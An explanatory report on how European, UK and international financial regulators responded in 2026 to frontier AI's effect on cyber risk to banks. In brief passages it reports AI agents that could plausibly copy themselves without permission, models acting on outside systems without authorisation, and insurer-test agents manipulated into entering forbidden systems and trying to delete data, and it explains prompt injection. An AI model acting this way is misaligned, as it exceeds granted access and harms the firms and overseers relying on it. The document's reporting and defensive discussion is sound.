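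The ESRB cites only one benchmark, a simulation called "The Last Ones", in which nobody was defending the network. The results are good evidence that models had become much better at attacking, but they cannot show whether attackers would beat a bank's security team. The ESRB acknowledges in a footnote that data on real-world use are limited. It considers the available evidence consistent, but that evidence supports the narrower finding that models discover many flaws, a large share of them serious.

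The ESRB's argument depends mostly on the speed of attacks, and for this it relies on what models are "reportedly" able to do. It gives no source for the reduction from weeks to hours and describes no case in which criminals used a frontier model to break into a bank. The formal warning states that malicious actors already use AI to improve their attacks, but it gives no examples.

In July, vetted defenders had the most capable cyber models and most criminals did not. The ESRB expected this head start to end eventually, as attackers obtained similar models through leaks, theft, their own development or open release. The release of Moonshot's model in November removed much of that head start, which makes the ESRB's claim more convincing at the end of the year than when it was published.

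The ESRB's description of how banks work is a good reason to expect attackers to benefit from new models sooner than banks do, and a better one than benchmark results. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, and they lose little if an attempt fails. A bank has to keep its services running, test each change and wait for its suppliers, some of which are slow to adopt new tools. It may also run old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. A bank probably couldn't remove these constraints within a few months. They don't establish how large the attackers' advantage will be, however.

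The ESRB expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, because models can also help banks detect attacks early, find flaws and repair them continuously. It adds that earlier technological changes eventually favoured defenders too, but does not say which ones. Its argument also implies a stronger reason. Much of the present danger comes from old flaws that nobody has found yet, and attackers can no longer use the ones that defenders find and fix. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show how quickly this can happen when a software maker has a good model and the staff to use it. The ESRB expects the benefits to arrive gradually over "the next few years", but new software will keep bringing new flaws.

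### Follow-up by the ESRB and the ECB

The ESRB said in its warning that it would reassess the threat every quarter. It cited the ECB's request that the largest euro-area banks prepare action plans by 31 October as an example of what authorities were already doing. In her October speech, Lagarde repeated the estimate that the time between an exploit's first use and widespread automated attacks could fall from weeks to hours. The Brussels Times's report of the speech described this as something that could happen as AI advances, whereas the ESRB's note had said that current models could reportedly already shorten the time this much.

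On 16 November the ECB published Wendelborn's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (2026) as part of its twice-yearly review of financial stability. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the ECB concluded that AI could favour attackers by making attacks cheaper and faster while defence became more expensive. The ECB again cited unequal access to advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), the wider review added that banks have to pay for frontier models and that regulation slows their decisions. Four days later Lagarde told a banking conference that the combination of AI and cyber threats was the worry that kept her awake.

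The ECB's latest annual review of the banks it supervises found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of them and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, as Walker reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026). This supports the ESRB's view that many banks were poorly prepared for faster attacks, although a deficiency in a supervisor's review can be much less serious than a flaw that lets an intruder stop payments.

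By early December, according to Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026), there were calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. On 4 December the ESRB issued another warning about financial stability, and iefimerida's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026) described the danger as a "triple shock" involving cyber attacks and AI.

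## The Bank of England's July 2026 assessment and the UK response

On 7 July 2026, twelve days after the ESRB adopted its warning, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) published its own assessment of frontier AI. The ESRB expected attackers to gain more than defenders in the near term, while the FPC left that question open and set out what would decide it. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the committee also said that repairing so many flaws could itself create systemic risk, even without any attacks.

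British firms were worried about cyber attacks even before developers announced the newest AI models. In a Bank survey from the first half of 2026, conducted before those announcements, 82% of respondents named cyber attacks among the five main risks to the UK financial system, and 26% considered them the biggest.

### What the outcome depends on

The FPC thought the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how much further the models improved, how quickly criminals and hostile states got access to them, and how quickly firms changed the way they find and fix flaws.

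Whether better models help attackers or banks more depends on which skills improve, as well as how much. Once a model has found a flaw and written an exploit, most of an attacker's work is done, but a bank that uses the same model to find the flaw must still confirm and rank it, find every system it affects, and test and install a fix. If models improve faster at finding and exploiting flaws than at these remaining steps, attackers gain. Attackers also need only one flaw that the bank has missed, while the bank has to deal with every serious one, including those in its suppliers' software.

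The FPC thought that defenders had the advantage in access to models for now, but it expected developers' restrictions and safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent it. Criminals could get around the safeguards, take over a legitimate customer's account or steal a model. The cost of running models was also falling. The FPC said an open-weight model might become dangerous before it fully caught up with the closed ones, because it costs less to run. An attacker only needs a model good enough for the target, which may not be the best available.

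Nearly all of the UK response concentrated on firms' own speed, the factor that financial regulators can influence most. The FPC expected old technology, slow approval procedures and large numbers of outside software components to delay firms. Each manual step puts a firm at a greater disadvantage as attackers get faster.

### The three scenarios

The FPC used three indicative scenarios to show how these factors might combine, but did not say how likely each one was. The scenarios differ mainly in how many known flaws remain unfixed and how much firms depend on the same suppliers.

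In the best case, models do not quickly gain much more offensive skill, their existing skills do not spread rapidly to malicious actors, and defenders adapt in time. Large firms, their main suppliers and important open-source projects find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them at scale, and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. The financial system still faces constant patching, occasional outages caused by the patches, and the diversion of money from other investment. Firms may also come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence. Attacks on other industries could leave some businesses short of cash and struggling to repay loans, but the committee assumed that banks' losses would be limited.

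In the middle scenario, models improve further but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. Large firms adapt well and smaller ones less so. The danger comes from what firms share, such as a small software supplier, a company that runs IT systems for several banks, or a telecoms network. An attack on one of these could disrupt many institutions at once. A supplier that suspects an intrusion could cause the same disruption by switching off its service to protect its customers.

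In the worst case, models become much better at cyberattacks, malicious actors get them quickly through leaks or open-weight releases, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog rises sharply, including in software that many firms use. Attackers can then exploit the same weakness at several firms, or firms install emergency patches before testing them properly. Suppliers cannot help all their customers at once. Disruption spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and people lose confidence partly because nobody can tell how bad the damage is.

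A backlog can grow quickly even when a firm falls only slightly behind. Suppose a bank learns of 500 flaws a month and can fix 500. If the number rises to 600 and the bank can still fix only 500, it will have 1,200 more unfixed flaws after a year. It would have to fix more than 600 a month to shrink the backlog. Most of the flaws would probably be minor, but attackers may be able to combine them.

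The middle scenario is the most useful of the three for regulators because it requires only that some firms adapt more slowly than others and that firms share suppliers, both of which were already true. The best and worst cases each need several things to go the same way. The middle scenario also shows that good defences at every large bank would not be enough.

### How patching could cause disruption without an attack

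In all three scenarios, the FPC expected firms to have to patch much more often and much faster, which it said would increase the rate of errors and the risk of disruption. Bailey wrote in a letter two days later that even without malicious use, the extra work could become a source of systemic risk.

Suppose, for example, that one software change in 1,000 causes an outage. A firm that makes 100 changes a month can expect an outage every ten months. If it has to make 1,000 changes a month, it can expect one every month, even if its staff are just as careful. If they rush and the failure rate doubles, it can expect two a month. To return to one outage every ten months while making 1,000 changes a month, the firm would have to reduce its failure rate to one in 10,000.

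Outages also coincide more often. Suppose 20 such firms have independent outages that last a day each. At the original rate, at least two firms would be down on the same day about once every 16 months. At ten times that rate, this would happen on about four days a month. A tenfold rise in outages therefore causes about a seventyfold rise in the number of days when more than one firm is down.

These failure rates are invented, and the FPC did not publish real ones. But it had evidence that software makers were fixing far more flaws than usual. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, normally published fewer than five vulnerabilities a month. Its May 2026 update covered 26, most of which frontier models had found by scanning its code. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, around 20 times its usual number.

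However, a software maker can put hundreds of fixes into one update, so the number of updates a bank must install rises more slowly than the number of flaws. A bank can also automate its tests and lower its failure rate with practice. The FPC's claim that firms will patch more is therefore well supported, but its claim that they will suffer many more outages is an inference about how they will cope.

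Most outages of this kind would also be too small to threaten the financial system. A bad update from a shared supplier is more dangerous, but even CrowdStrike's in 2024 did little harm to consumers of financial services. An outage caused by patching would probably do systemic damage only if it hit a payment or settlement system, lasted longer than a day, or happened when markets were already under strain. In July, the FPC thought it increasingly likely that several of the weaknesses it saw in financial markets would cause trouble at the same time.

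### Bailey's letter to the Treasury Committee

On 25 June the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Bank and the Treasury, wrote to Andrew Bailey about frontier AI and cyber security. Bailey, who was also warning other governments as chair of the FSB, replied on 9 July that three things limited the danger at that time: models had not shown that they could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world, they could be expensive to use at scale, and developers gave only trusted partners access to the most powerful versions. He wrote that organisations seemed so far to have used them mainly to find and repair flaws.

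His evidence on reliability was partly indirect. The FPC's report, which uses nearly the same words, cites a May study by METR, which found that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but not robustly. This suggests that they would also struggle to stay hidden in a bank's network, but METR did not test attacks on banks.

Bailey did not expect any of these limits to last indefinitely. Models had already overcome constraints that had seemed important, often sooner than experts expected. The abilities they still needed for a covert attack, such as reasoning through long tasks and recovering from errors, were closely related to the ones that had improved most. Developers were also using AI to speed up parts of their own research. He shared the FPC's view that the barriers to access would not last.

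Within five months, Moonshot AI's open-weight release in November had proved him right about access. His point about reliability held up better, because even the "Zero Energy" results did not show that a model could go unnoticed in a well-defended bank. In its next assessment, published on 26 November in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC said that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability, and drew attention to progress in AI agents and open-weight models. By then two of the three factors had moved towards the FPC's worst case, and there was still little evidence on how fast firms were adapting.

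The MPs had also asked who was in charge. Bailey answered that regulators, government and the security authorities shared responsibility, with the Treasury as the lead department for the sector's resilience. He would not say how well prepared individual firms were, because that information was confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check individual firms' preparedness, which the Bank considered the most important thing for firms to get right.

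### The joint statement of May and the industry's guidance

The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury had told firms what to do before the FPC published its assessment. They issued a joint statement on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news blog. It set out steps that banks, insurers and market infrastructures should take under existing rules, in five areas:

- **Governance and strategy.** Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to direct the firm's response. Spending should reflect the greater danger from old systems that their makers no longer support.
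- **Vulnerabilities.** Firms should be able to rank and fix flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk of outages.
- **Third parties.** Firms should know which outside applications, software libraries and services they have connected to their networks, including open-source ones, and be ready to fix large numbers of flaws that other people find in them.
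- **Protection.** Firms should limit who can reach which systems and data, so that a model has less to attack. The FCA text also asks them to consider automated defences that work at a speed comparable to an AI-driven attack.
- **Response and recovery.** Firms should be able to restore services quickly, and should consider the advice on cyber resilience that the regulators published in October 2025.

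Little in this list is specific to AI. The National Cyber Security Centre also considered established basics, such as quick patching and careful access control, the most effective near-term defence. But the statement required more of firms than it might seem to. UK firms already had to prepare for "severe but plausible" disruption, and Bailey told MPs that frontier AI had raised the level of disruption that counted as such. A recovery plan that supervisors accepted in 2025 might therefore fall short in 2026, even though the rules had not changed.

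The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank chairs jointly with UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gave firms more detailed help. It brought firms and authorities together in May, ran a webinar on reducing the risk, and issued guidance in June with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. In September the FCA published what firms had told it about their experience. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), firms had become better at finding and analysing flaws with AI, but the results depended on "harness engineering", meaning the controls and processes around the model. The FCA said the publication created no new rules, guidance or expectations. A month later Hodge, in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* (2026), described the regulator's concern that firms' existing controls could not keep up.

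### Stress tests and ways to recover

Individual firms can prepare for their own failures but can't test what happens when many firms fail together. The Bank was working AI into its cyber tests, in addition to its tests of herding among traders. In July it said the cyber tests would probably need to give more weight to disruption at many firms at once and to failures that spread through shared suppliers.

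The Bank's next cyber and operational resilience stress test, in 2027, will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to an incident and restore services. Because models improve substantially within months, the test will be more useful for showing which services fail together than for predicting what models can do in 2027. The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to try to break into firms' systems. In October CMORG rehearsed the failure of a global cloud provider, and the authorities planned a December exercise on how they would coordinate during several simultaneous AI-related incidents.

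The Bank also questioned whether firms could recover well enough. It was considering whether to expect more of the systems behind services critical to financial stability.

One was a "bare metal rebuild", in which a firm starts with empty machines, cut off from its normal network, and reinstalls the operating system, the applications and finally the data from copies it trusts. After a serious intrusion, a firm may not know which machines the attacker has altered, and restoring them from an ordinary backup could bring the attacker's software back. A rebuild removes most of the places where that software could hide, but it takes time. A bank also has to know that its copies predate the intrusion, and then recover the transactions made since. A full rebuild could easily miss the FPC's end-of-day deadline for critical payments.

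The other example was a "stand-in facility", a separate system that provides a minimum level of service while the main one is out of action. A bank might use one to send only its most urgent payments. This could meet the deadline, but the facility needs recent data and must not share the weakness that disabled the main system. If both run the same software, an attacker may be able to disable both with the same exploit. A separate design avoids this, but the firm has to build, patch and test a system it may never use. Firms could reduce the cost by sharing a facility, but it would then become another common point of failure.

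In July the Bank described these as options to consider, alongside sharing more information and defences across the industry. That month it also set up a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum for regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and firms with access to advanced models. Its new Systemic Resilience Council first met in early December. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) reported that the Bank used the meeting to urge firms to adopt encryption that future quantum computers could not break. The FPC had linked AI to quantum computing in July, when it said AI's rapid progress showed that other technologies might also advance faster than expected.

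### Critical third parties

A bank can't inspect or repair a cloud company's systems and has little bargaining power over the company. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore gave regulators powers over critical third parties, which are suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. The regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but regulators could not oversee any supplier until the Treasury had designated it.

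The Treasury took another 18 months to do so. In October 2025 a cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee published the report on AI that criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach, and Bailey acknowledged in his July letter that the MPs had stressed the importance of putting the regime into effect. The delay is the easiest of their criticisms to substantiate, because the powers existed throughout the spring, when Mythos and GPT-5.5 appeared, but did not yet apply to any company.

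On 10 July, the day after Bailey's letter, the Treasury announced the first designations of critical third parties. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, they were made under the regulations that took effect three days later. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the regional or UK businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly. The companies must comply with six fundamental rules, similar to the broad principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. Tech Monitor adds that they must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. In November the Treasury designated five more suppliers, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine,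 according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

These duties are binding, unlike most of the UK response, but they only partly address the FPC's middle scenario. The committee was particularly concerned about smaller shared suppliers and common software components, but the first designations went to some of the world's largest technology companies, which can afford good security. An open-source library that thousands of firms use may have a few volunteer maintainers and no company for the Treasury to designate. Both the FPC and Bailey recognised that some important suppliers might fall below the threshold for designation. Banks remain responsible for managing the risk from both these suppliers and the designated ones.

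Finance also depends on energy and telecoms, which financial regulators do not supervise. The FPC hoped that the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen those sectors, if the authorities implemented it effectively.

### The November consultation

On 19 November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened the consultation on cyber risk that the FPC had promised in July. The proposed guidance explains how existing rules on governance, resilience and suppliers apply to cyber security, and adds no new rules. Firms have until 26 February 2027 to respond.

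The regulators published their advice on AI as non-binding "effective practices", separate from the consultation. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to* (2026) reports their warning that advanced systems can let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days rather than weeks or months. The regulators want firms to replace periodic searches for flaws with continuous monitoring of anything an attacker could use, including badly configured systems, starting with internet-facing systems. They also warned that an AI model can give different results when it checks the same system twice, so staff have to validate its findings.

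They also encouraged firms to install patches automatically where feasible, preferably by "hot patching", which updates a system without stopping it. This shortens the time attackers have to exploit a published flaw and avoids planned interruptions. But if a patch is faulty, automatic installation could spread the fault through a firm before anyone notices. A firm can reconcile hot patching with the FCA's advice after the CrowdStrike outage by automating both the tests and a staged release, though this adds some delay. In practice, the FPC's argument about patching raises the question of how much delay to accept, and the answer differs between an internet-facing website and a settlement system.

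In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. 64% said awareness of frontier AI had most increased management attention to finding and patching flaws. This shows that boards had noticed the problem, but not that their firms were patching faster. The FCA received 52% more reports of cyber incidents in October 2026 than in May 2025, the previous 18-month peak, but the total does not show how many of the incidents involved AI.

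Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the decision not to write more rules and said firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. UK Finance (2026) had repeated the FPC's view in July that cyber risk was not new but AI could change its speed, scale and economics. The cost of cyber resilience may matter more to small firms than the wording of the guidance. The FPC had previously found that this cost was a significant barrier to their growth, and in July it said faster patching strengthened the case for shared defences. It welcomed plans by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, for a national system that would use advanced AI to defend against attacks at machine speed.

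## The Financial Stability Board's warning to the G20 and its guidance for firms

Andrew Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and in August 2026 he wrote in that role to the governments of the G20, a group of large economies, to warn them about frontier AI. His letter deals mainly with cyber attacks that frontier models could make worse. The FSB was then writing guidance on AI for financial firms, which it finished in October. That guidance mainly covers AI that banks and insurers choose to use themselves, so a firm that followed all of it could still face much of the danger described in the letter.

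### The June plenary

The FSB's members met in London on 1 June. In its account of the meeting, the Financial Stability Board (2026) said that the conflict in the Middle East and the arrival of powerful frontier models had complicated the outlook since November. Members thought the models might sharply increase cyber risk, and that patching was important but could add to the problems if firms rushed it or did it badly. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) developed the point about patching at length five weeks later.

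Bailey's letters did not focus on AI before the summer. He wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors ahead of their meeting on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Mondo Visione's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), that letter dealt with the Middle East conflict, high asset prices and borrowing by investment funds and other non-banks. Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system* described the August letter's focus on AI as a departure from his previous two letters.

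### What the August letter claims

The letter is dated 28 August, and the FSB published it on 31 August, as ministers began a two-day meeting in Asheville, North Carolina. Bailey wrote that the "most immediate concern" for the financial system was the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk, according to Gizmodo's *Bank of England Governor Warns AI Represents Threat to the Global Economy*. He said frontier AI might change the speed, scale and economics of attacks, which could undermine confidence across the whole system, especially because so many firms depend on a few suppliers. The letter makes the same argument as the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) and the FPC did in July, but much more briefly.

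Bailey asked governments to act on the models themselves. He wrote that many countries had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models (Pinsent Masons, *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*). He thought "appropriate steps" to support safe release "on a global basis" should be a priority (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). He prefaced this with "in my view", so it carries less weight than a recommendation agreed by the FSB's members.

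"Appropriate steps" could mean that governments require tests before release, which might stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. It could also mean that they arrange early access for banks in many countries, so that more banks could find their own flaws before criminals did. These aims can conflict, because every additional organisation with early access is another place from which a model could leak. The United States had faced this trade-off with its export controls in June.

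Bailey also wrote in the letter that differences between countries in law, cyber capability and the capacity to recover could become a source of vulnerability. A well-run bank can lose a service because its supplier is in a country that recovers slowly. One government's restrictions can do little about an open-weight model from another country, such as the one Moonshot AI released in November.

Bailey told firms to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and repeated the FPC's caution that faster patching carries its own risks, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. He wanted firms to be able to rebuild important systems from "bare metal", an option the Bank of England was already considering for the UK. He also wanted them to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as quoted in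 ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

The last request is probably the hardest for a firm to meet, because many recovery plans depend on outside help. Suppose 30 banks rely on the same specialist company to rebuild their systems after an attack, and the company can work on three banks at a time, taking four days for each. A bank attacked alone would be running again in four days, but if all 30 were attacked together, the last three would wait 36 days for work to start. Each bank's plan would look sound when its own staff tested it, because no bank could see how many others relied on the same company.

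In the letter, Bailey also describes AI as a market risk. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) summarises his concern about high prices for AI-related investments, investors' growing use of borrowed money, and the stakes that AI companies and large cloud providers hold in one another. Those stakes could spread losses between markets and countries. A cloud company could therefore cause harm either by failing as a supplier or by losing value as an investment. Bailey warned that a large shock could set off several weaknesses at once, but did not present cyber attacks as the only possible trigger.

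### What the letter does not claim

Bailey's letter said that frontier models were showing "increasingly sophisticated autonomy", but it did not call AI agents a systemic threat or warn about agents escaping control. His advice to firms concerns software flaws, patching, suppliers and recovery. Over the summer, models under evaluation had acted on outside computer systems without permission, but *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) noted that the letter did not directly address the best-known case.

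The letter is also more cautious than some of the coverage. Bailey wrote that frontier AI "may" be able to change cyber risk and that this "could" damage confidence, and he also saw significant opportunities for defenders. Central Banking's headline said he had warned that AI could "crash" the global financial system.

### The response of the G20 and the October letter

The ministers in Asheville put more emphasis on growth. According to CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026), they backed investment in AI and digital infrastructure, and called for responsible innovation, financial stability and stronger measures against financial crime that uses new technology. The U.S. Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026) records that they also discussed with companies how to promote growth and innovation led by the private sector. The Financial Stability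 Board (2026) said it was looking at what it could do about frontier AI "within its mandate and expertise". This limits its role, because its expertise is in finance, while technology companies and, in some cases, their governments decide whether to release a model.

Bailey wrote again on 12 October, before another meeting of the same ministers and governors. This time he named AI alongside volatile government bond markets and weaknesses in private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders), according to Markets Media's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026). The letter introduced several reports requested by the United States, which held the G20 presidency, including the final guidance for firms. The FSB expected the safe adoption of AI to remain an important part of its work in 2027.

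### The twelve sound practices

The FSB published the guidance as a draft on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and released the final report on 15 October. It covers every kind of AI, from the statistical models that lenders have used for years to agents. The draft says adoption has accelerated since 2024. Banks are moving quickly in areas such as fraud detection and document handling, but are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions when dealing with customers. The FSB also warns that not adopting AI can be risky, for example if a firm becomes worse than its competitors at catching fraud.

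The first four practices concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern each use of AI from selection to retirement. In the final version, as listed by Turner (2026), in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services*, they are:

1. **Strategic direction and oversight.** Senior leaders make sure that the use of AI fits the firm's business and the risks it is willing to take.
2. **Governance and accountability.** Particular people are responsible for AI and its risks.
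3. **AI risk management.** The firm adds AI to its existing risk procedures and keeps records of where it uses AI.
4. **Organisational adaptability.** The firm updates its skills and controls as the technology changes.
5. **Risk assessment.** Staff judge how important and how risky each use is, before it starts and afterwards.
6. **Technology selection.** The firm chooses a model that suits the task and its risks.
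7. **Data governance.** Data for training, testing and running AI is accurate, complete and secure.
8. **Explainability and transparency.** Staff understand how a system reaches its results, or add other controls where they can't.
9. **Performance management.** The firm tests each system and keeps monitoring it.
10. **Human oversight.** People supervise each system to a degree that matches its risks and autonomy.
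11. **Cyber and ICT security.** The firm prepares for cyber threats that involve AI.
12. **Third-party risk management.** The firm manages its dependence on outside AI suppliers.

The FSB wants firms to apply these in proportion. A large bank that uses AI in a critical service may need stronger versions, while a small insurer that uses AI to summarise documents may need only a few.

### Human oversight of AI agents

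Under the tenth practice, the right amount of oversight depends on how important and risky the task is, how autonomous and complex the system is, and how well people can explain what it does. Agents need closer supervision on all these counts, but they are useful largely because they work faster than the people who would supervise them.

A firm can have someone approve each action before the agent takes it. Suppose an agent takes 3,000 actions a day and each check takes a minute. The checks would take 50 hours a day, enough work for more than six full-time employees, and the firm would lose most of what it hoped to save. If only the riskiest 2% go to a person, the checks take an hour. But the firm then relies on a filter to pick out the 2%, and no one checks a dangerous action that the filter misses.

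A case study in the final report shows why approving results may also come too late. During tests at a large life insurer, people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. If it had succeeded, someone reviewing its work at the end of the day would have found the files already gone. For actions that are hard to reverse, the firm needs to limit what the agent can access. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete it, even if it misunderstands its task.

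Turner also lists the loss of employees' skills among the risks in the report. This loss gradually weakens oversight. A claims handler with ten years' experience of assessing claims can often tell when an agent's decision looks wrong, but a successor who has only approved the agent's decisions has had much less practice.

### Cyber risk and the firm's own AI

Under the eleventh practice, firms should include AI-related attacks in their tests and exercises, share relevant information with others, and use AI for their own defence where appropriate.

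These steps apply to two dangers. One is an attacker who uses a model to break into a bank's ordinary systems, which is the main subject of Bailey's letter. In a footnote, the draft mentions the misuse of models that can find flaws and write working exploits. The other danger is an attack on AI that the bank runs. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. The attacker may not need to break into anything, because the bank has already given the agent access to its systems.

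Ordinary patching offers limited protection against prompt injection because the weakness lies in how the model handles text, and the bank usually can't rewrite the model. Limiting what the agent can access helps more. A bank that deploys many agents for efficiency therefore gives attackers new ways in while it is still trying to fix existing weaknesses.

The practice would help a firm learn how it might cope with an attack on itself, but preparing for simultaneous disruption, as Bailey requested, also requires exercises across the sector, such as those the UK authorities were planning.

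### Dependence on outside AI suppliers

Most financial firms cannot build a frontier model, so they rent access to one. The twelfth practice is for these firms to consider the supplier's performance, transparency and data quality, the concentration of the supply chain, and how they would keep operating if the service stopped.

Firms can check some of these more easily than others. A bank can measure how well a model answers the bank's own test questions, but it will find it much harder to learn what data the developer trained the model on or which other companies the developer relies on. Two apparently separate AI suppliers may run on the same cloud, which would give a bank that uses both less protection than it expects.

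Anthropic shut off two models in June because of the export controls. A bank with a second model ready could have switched, but even an equally capable substitute may behave differently. Instructions and checks designed for one model may not work with another, so a bank has to test the replacement before it needs it.

Even if each bank plans well, the system can still be exposed. If most banks choose the same backup supplier, they will all turn to it at the same time if their main one fails, and it may not have enough computing power to serve them. A bank's risk manager has little reason to prevent this and no way to find out which supplier other banks have chosen. Authorities would have to collect and compare the banks' plans.

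### The responses and the final text

The Financial Stability Board (2026) published more than 120 responses to the draft from large banks such as JPMorgan Chase and UBS, from Visa and Mastercard, and from many trade associations, consultants and campaign groups. The trade associations mostly liked the draft and wanted it to stay flexible. UK Finance (2026) expressed "broad support" and sought clarity and consistent implementation rather than additional requirements. GFMA (2026), which represents large banks and other firms in the financial markets, also welcomed the work, but it wanted a principles-based text and did not want the practices or case studies used prescriptively. Its concern about the case studies is reasonable, because a supervisor who expected one insurer's controls everywhere would impose costs on firms with different risks.

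Other respondents thought the draft covered too little. *Response to Consultation*, from Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the draft's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution". That limit is the draft's main weakness as a response to systemic risk, because each firm carries out the twelve practices for itself, while the danger arises when firms rely on the same supplier or fallback.

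Finspector's *Response to Consultation* asked for more on market conduct and consumer protection. The draft recognised that AI could both help and harm cyber security, and Finspector argued that AI could also improve or worsen the way firms treat their customers. EthicAI, a British company that assesses other organisations' use of AI, pointed out in its *Response to Consultation* that what organisations attest to can differ from what an assessor observes. A bank could truthfully report that a person approves every decision, for instance, when that person approves hundreds an hour without reading them.

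The final report keeps the twelve practices, divided into groups of four and eight. According to Turner, the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risks. The material on agents fits a consultation question about whether the draft struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as agents.

The practices remain voluntary and firms can adapt them, which is what the trade associations most wanted. The additions partly address the critics' objections. Better records give an outside assessor something to check a firm's claims against, although the guidance does not require any firm to invite an assessor in. The new material on third parties may help a bank understand its own suppliers, but it cannot resolve the objection about risks between firms, because the report still sets out practices for individual institutions.

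### The limits of the guidance

When the FSB published the draft guidance, it said that it had not developed the practices to address risks from frontier models, though some of them would help, according to Orrick (2026). This is the guidance's largest gap, and it makes the guidance a poor measure of how the FSB responded to Mythos and its successors, even though the final version appeared three days after a letter that mentioned AI risks.

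The guidance is also addressed to companies that use AI, not those that develop it. A bank can decline to buy a model it considers unsafe, but this does not stop a criminal from using the same model against the bank. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google appears in the FSB's list of published responses, which is understandable because the guidance makes no direct requests of them. Bailey raised the release of models with governments in his August letter, but the FSB cannot make governments act.

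Two other international bodies have written about AI and cyber risk, but like the Financial Stability Board, they cannot order a bank to change its systems. The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises the finance ministries and central banks of seven large economies, has said that firms could use AI to detect fraud, rank software patches and monitor suppliers, and that criminals could use it to write more convincing phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published an article on AI and cyber attacks in May 2026.

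AI changes quickly, and the FSB can revise voluntary guidance much faster than dozens of countries can amend their laws. It has said it will update these practices. The FSB "strongly encouraged" boards to refer to them, and the law firm Skadden expected them to influence supervisors. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advised financial institutions to compare their controls with the draft and keep a central inventory of their AI systems. If supervisors start asking for that inventory during inspections, banks will find it difficult to treat the practice as optional.

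## What supervisors in the United States, the euro area, Canada and Asia asked of banks

Bank supervisors, unlike the FSB, can require a particular bank to act. On 7 July 2026 Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly. She told them to submit by 31 October a plan for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The Federal Reserve paid growing attention to AI in its stability reports during the year, but did not use them to require American banks to do anything. Banks in Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong already had to follow detailed cyber rules that did not mention frontier models.

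### The ECB's letter to chief executives

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) described faster attacks as a long-term shift rather than a problem with any single model. She wrote that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of risks that were not entirely new. Each bank's plan had to set out specific measures, with the people responsible, the resources and the dates.

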